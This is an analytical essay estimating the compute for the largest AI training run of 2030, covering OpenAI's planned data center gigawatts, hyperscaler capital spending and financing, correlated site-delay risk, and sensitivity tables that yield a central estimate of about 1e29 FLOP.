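OpenAI has 11.2 gigawatts in the middle case, 8.7 more than the operating capacity in the table. Epoch AI estimated that a data center typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $30 billion for IT hardware. The extra capacity would cost about $380 billion at that price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a higher estimate of up to $50 billion per gigawatt, according to The Information.

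Most of that money would come from landlords, cloud companies and their lenders, and the large operators already spend more on capital projects than their operations bring in. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026, against $542.9 billion of cash from operations. This had not happened in any earlier period since at least 2011.

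Epoch AI had predicted in June that the companies' capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow, because spending was growing by about 70% a year and cash flow by 23%. If both rates continued, spending would be 3.4 times cash flow by mid-2030, and outside financing would have to cover 70% of it. Growth in spending will almost certainly slow before then.

Spending hasn't slowed yet. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) put the 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at $720 billion to $740 billion and considered $1 trillion likely in 2027. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion, but only because other companies delivered capacity late. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments.

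The operators also have other sources of money. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reported that the same five companies had raised $255 billion from shares and bonds by June, more than twice the total for all of 2025. They also cut share buybacks by 83%. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reported that Meta's free cash flow turned negative in the third quarter, but that the company still had over $82 billion in cash and securities.

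S&P expects six large operators to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026). Most new campuses for 2030 have to break ground in 2027 or early 2028, when the operators will still depend on investors.

OpenAI is in a weaker position than the operators. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reported that its annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its plan. The company expected to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, reported that OpenAI had cut a funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and was still struggling to fill it.

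Even so, a source told Forlini that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to last nearly three years at the current burn rate. But its plans assume much more spending. A July investor presentation projected $856 billion of compute spending and $278 billion of cash burn, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

Oracle charges $13 billion per gigawatt per year, so 11.2 gigawatts would cost OpenAI about $146 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by 35% a year until mid-2030 to cover the rent alone. AI developers have been growing much faster than that, though OpenAI has grown more slowly this autumn. In the high case, its revenue would have to grow by more than 50% a year.

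Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a study of Anthropic, gives the best argument that money won't be the limit. It identified nearly $50 billion of debt for a buildout that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. About $35 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips, and $15 billion for five data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power.

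Suppliers made most of this lending possible. Broadcom agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic defaults, and Google supports the rent on the data centers. Other lenders provided $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the supported debt. Their rate is higher partly because they are repaid last.

Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. The evidence since then is mixed. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, while OpenAI couldn't fill a funding round a quarter of that size. For now the shortage seems to affect OpenAI more than the industry, so its only effect may be that another company does the largest training run of 2030.

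### Failures that come together

If sites succeeded or failed independently, errors would mostly cancel out in a large total. Suppose there are n sites of equal size, each with a chance p of opening in time, and the correlation between any two is ρ. The standard deviation of the share that opens is

√( p(1 − p) × (1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ) )

If p is 65%, roughly the middle result for OpenAI, and the sites are uncorrelated, the standard deviation is 15 percentage points for 10 sites and 5 for 100. With a correlation of 0.3, it is 29 points for 10 sites and 26 for 100. Adding sites then hardly reduces the standard deviation, because most of the remaining risk is shared among them. The 0.3 is only an illustration, but some correlation is certain.

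A delay to Nvidia's Rubin chips would affect nearly every campus due in 2028. Many projects with their own power plants need turbines from the same few manufacturers. Political risk could also spread across states. Landymore linked a fall in AI shares to worries about spending and to possible regulation after the midterm elections.

The projects' closest connection is financial. OpenAI is the tenant at every site in its table. Broadcom designs chips with OpenAI and also backs Anthropic's debt, and Nvidia has guaranteed part of OpenAI's rent in Ohio. On 4 December, after the report about OpenAI's revenue, CoreWeave's shares were down 12% and Nvidia's 8%, though a Senate hearing also put pressure on Nvidia.

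Correlation changes the outcomes a forecaster should plan for, even though the expected total stays at 9.7 gigawatts. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance of a severe shock that leaves only 40% of OpenAI's planned capacity running on time. For the average to stay at 65%, the share without a shock must be about 73%. OpenAI would then have a 75% chance of having 11 gigawatts at known sites and a 25% chance of having 6.

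### The estimate

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known sites | 7.7 GW | 9.7 GW | 11.7 GW |
| Sites not yet announced | 0 | 1.5 GW | 5.4 GW |
| Share given to one run | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| Power implied by that share | 1.2 GW | 2.8 GW | 6.0 GW |
| Largest campus | 1.6 GW | 2.6 GW | 3.5 GW, linked to others |
| **Power for the run** | **1.2 GW** | **2.6 GW** | **6.0 GW** |
| H100e per MW | 2,540 | 2,540 | 3,970 |
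| Peak FLOP/s per H100e | 1e15 | 1.98e15 | 1.98e15 |
| Utilization | 30% | 35% | 40% |
| Run length | 120 days | 200 days | 260 days |
| **Training compute** | **9.5e27 FLOP** | **7.9e28 FLOP** | **4.2e29 FLOP** |

The middle case assumes that the Ohio campus opens half a year late and has 2.6 gigawatts in mid-June 2030. The resulting run would use about 4,000 times GPT-4's training compute, or 40% of the 2e29 FLOP that Epoch AI thought in 2024 would be feasible. The high case is slightly too high, because a 260-day run would have to start in April, when a little less capacity would be open.

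The next table shows how the estimate changes when one input is changed at a time. The higher figures in the first three rows require OpenAI to link its sites, since the Ohio site alone would limit the run to 2.6 gigawatts.

| Input | Range | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Share given to one run | 15–35% | 5.1e28 to 1.2e29 |
| Known sites | 7.7–11.7 GW | 7.0e28 to 1.0e29 |
| Sites not yet announced | 0–5.4 GW | 7.4e28 to 1.1e29 |
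| Run length | 120–260 days | 4.7e28 to 1.0e29 |
| Peak FLOP/s per H100e | 1e15–1.98e15 | 4.0e28 to 7.9e28 |
| H100e per MW | 2,540–3,970 | 7.9e28 to 1.2e29 |
| Utilization | 30–40% | 6.8e28 to 9.0e28 |

The share given to one run matters most, changing the estimate by a factor of 2.3 across its range. Run length changes it by a factor of about 2.2, and the peak rate, which depends mainly on the number format, by about 2. The discounts on known sites change it by a factor of only 1.4, although most arguments about data center announcements are about those discounts. One site can still matter a great deal, since if Ohio were canceled and OpenAI couldn't link its other campuses, the run would have 1.6 gigawatts and reach 4.9e28 FLOP.

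The full range from low to high is wider than a forecaster should use, because reaching either end would require every input to push the estimate in the same direction. If the inputs varied independently, combining their effects on a logarithmic scale would give about 3e28 to 1.8e29 FLOP. But they aren't fully independent, because a financial shock could delay known sites, stop new ones and lead OpenAI to prioritize computing for paying customers over training. Those three changes alone would cut the training run to 1.2 gigawatts and 3.6e28 FLOP, so the lower end should probably extend to about 2e28 FLOP.

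OpenAI could come close to 2e29 without any more power. The same 2.6 gigawatts would reach 1.8e29 with the newer chips, 40% utilization and a 260-day run. A forecaster can therefore expect 2e29 without assuming a giant campus, but only if the chips, utilization and run length all turn out well.

### Checks against independent totals

*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) uses a worldwide inventory of data centers and multiplies the capacity of each planned one by a realization factor for its stage of development. It puts AI-oriented capacity at 13.8 gigawatts in 2024 and projects 48.5 gigawatts by 2030, including 35.3 in the United States. If OpenAI kept its recent 10–15% share of the world's computing, it would have 5 to 7 gigawatts in 2030. A quarter of that would support a training run of about 4e28 to 6e28 FLOP,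 somewhat below the middle case.

The projection of 48.5 gigawatts for 2030 is probably too low. Epoch AI's 99 tracked sites total 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, which appears to be operating capacity, since the five largest planned campuses alone would come to 9 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. If it covers the same share of power, the world already has about 34 gigawatts of IT power, or 41 to 51 gigawatts of facility power. Capacity would then grow by only about 40% by 2030, or less if the 48.5 gigawatts is facility power. But the uncertainty in the coverage puts the current IT figure between 20 and 52 gigawatts, and at the low end capacity could still roughly double. Xie and colleagues based their projection on documented expansion plans and added nothing for plans that companies hadn't published yet.

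The study's list of the largest campuses also differs from Epoch AI's. Its top four, which total 10.1 gigawatts, are Project Matador in Texas, Hyperion, Wildcat Ridge in Pennsylvania and Abilene. Epoch AI's June list included neither Matador nor Wildcat Ridge. Because Abilene is in the top four, the study must either give Ohio and Fairwater Wisconsin less capacity than Abilene in 2030 or leave them out.

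Higher totals fit the middle case better. If OpenAI's 11.2 gigawatts were 10–15% of the world's capacity, the world total would be 75 to 112 gigawatts of IT power, two to three times what probably exists now. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) forecast that the world would add more than 100 gigawatts of data center capacity in five years, about half of what companies had announced. At roughly that pace, the world would add 70 gigawatts by mid-2030, bringing the total to about 104. But TechInsights counted all kinds of data centers, so AI's share would be smaller.

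These figures are for OpenAI, and the largest run of 2030 could come from another developer. Google already trains across several campuses and probably has more computing capacity than OpenAI. Xie and colleagues expect 3.8 gigawatts in Louisiana by 2030, presumably nearly all of it at Meta's Hyperion campus. If that is IT power and Meta used the whole campus for one run, the run would reach about 1.2e29 FLOP on the middle assumptions. The largest of several companies' runs will usually exceed the run expected from any one of them, so about 1e29 FLOP is a reasonable central estimate for the industry. The chance of reaching 2e29 FLOP seems to be around one in ten for OpenAI and perhaps one in five for at least one developer.
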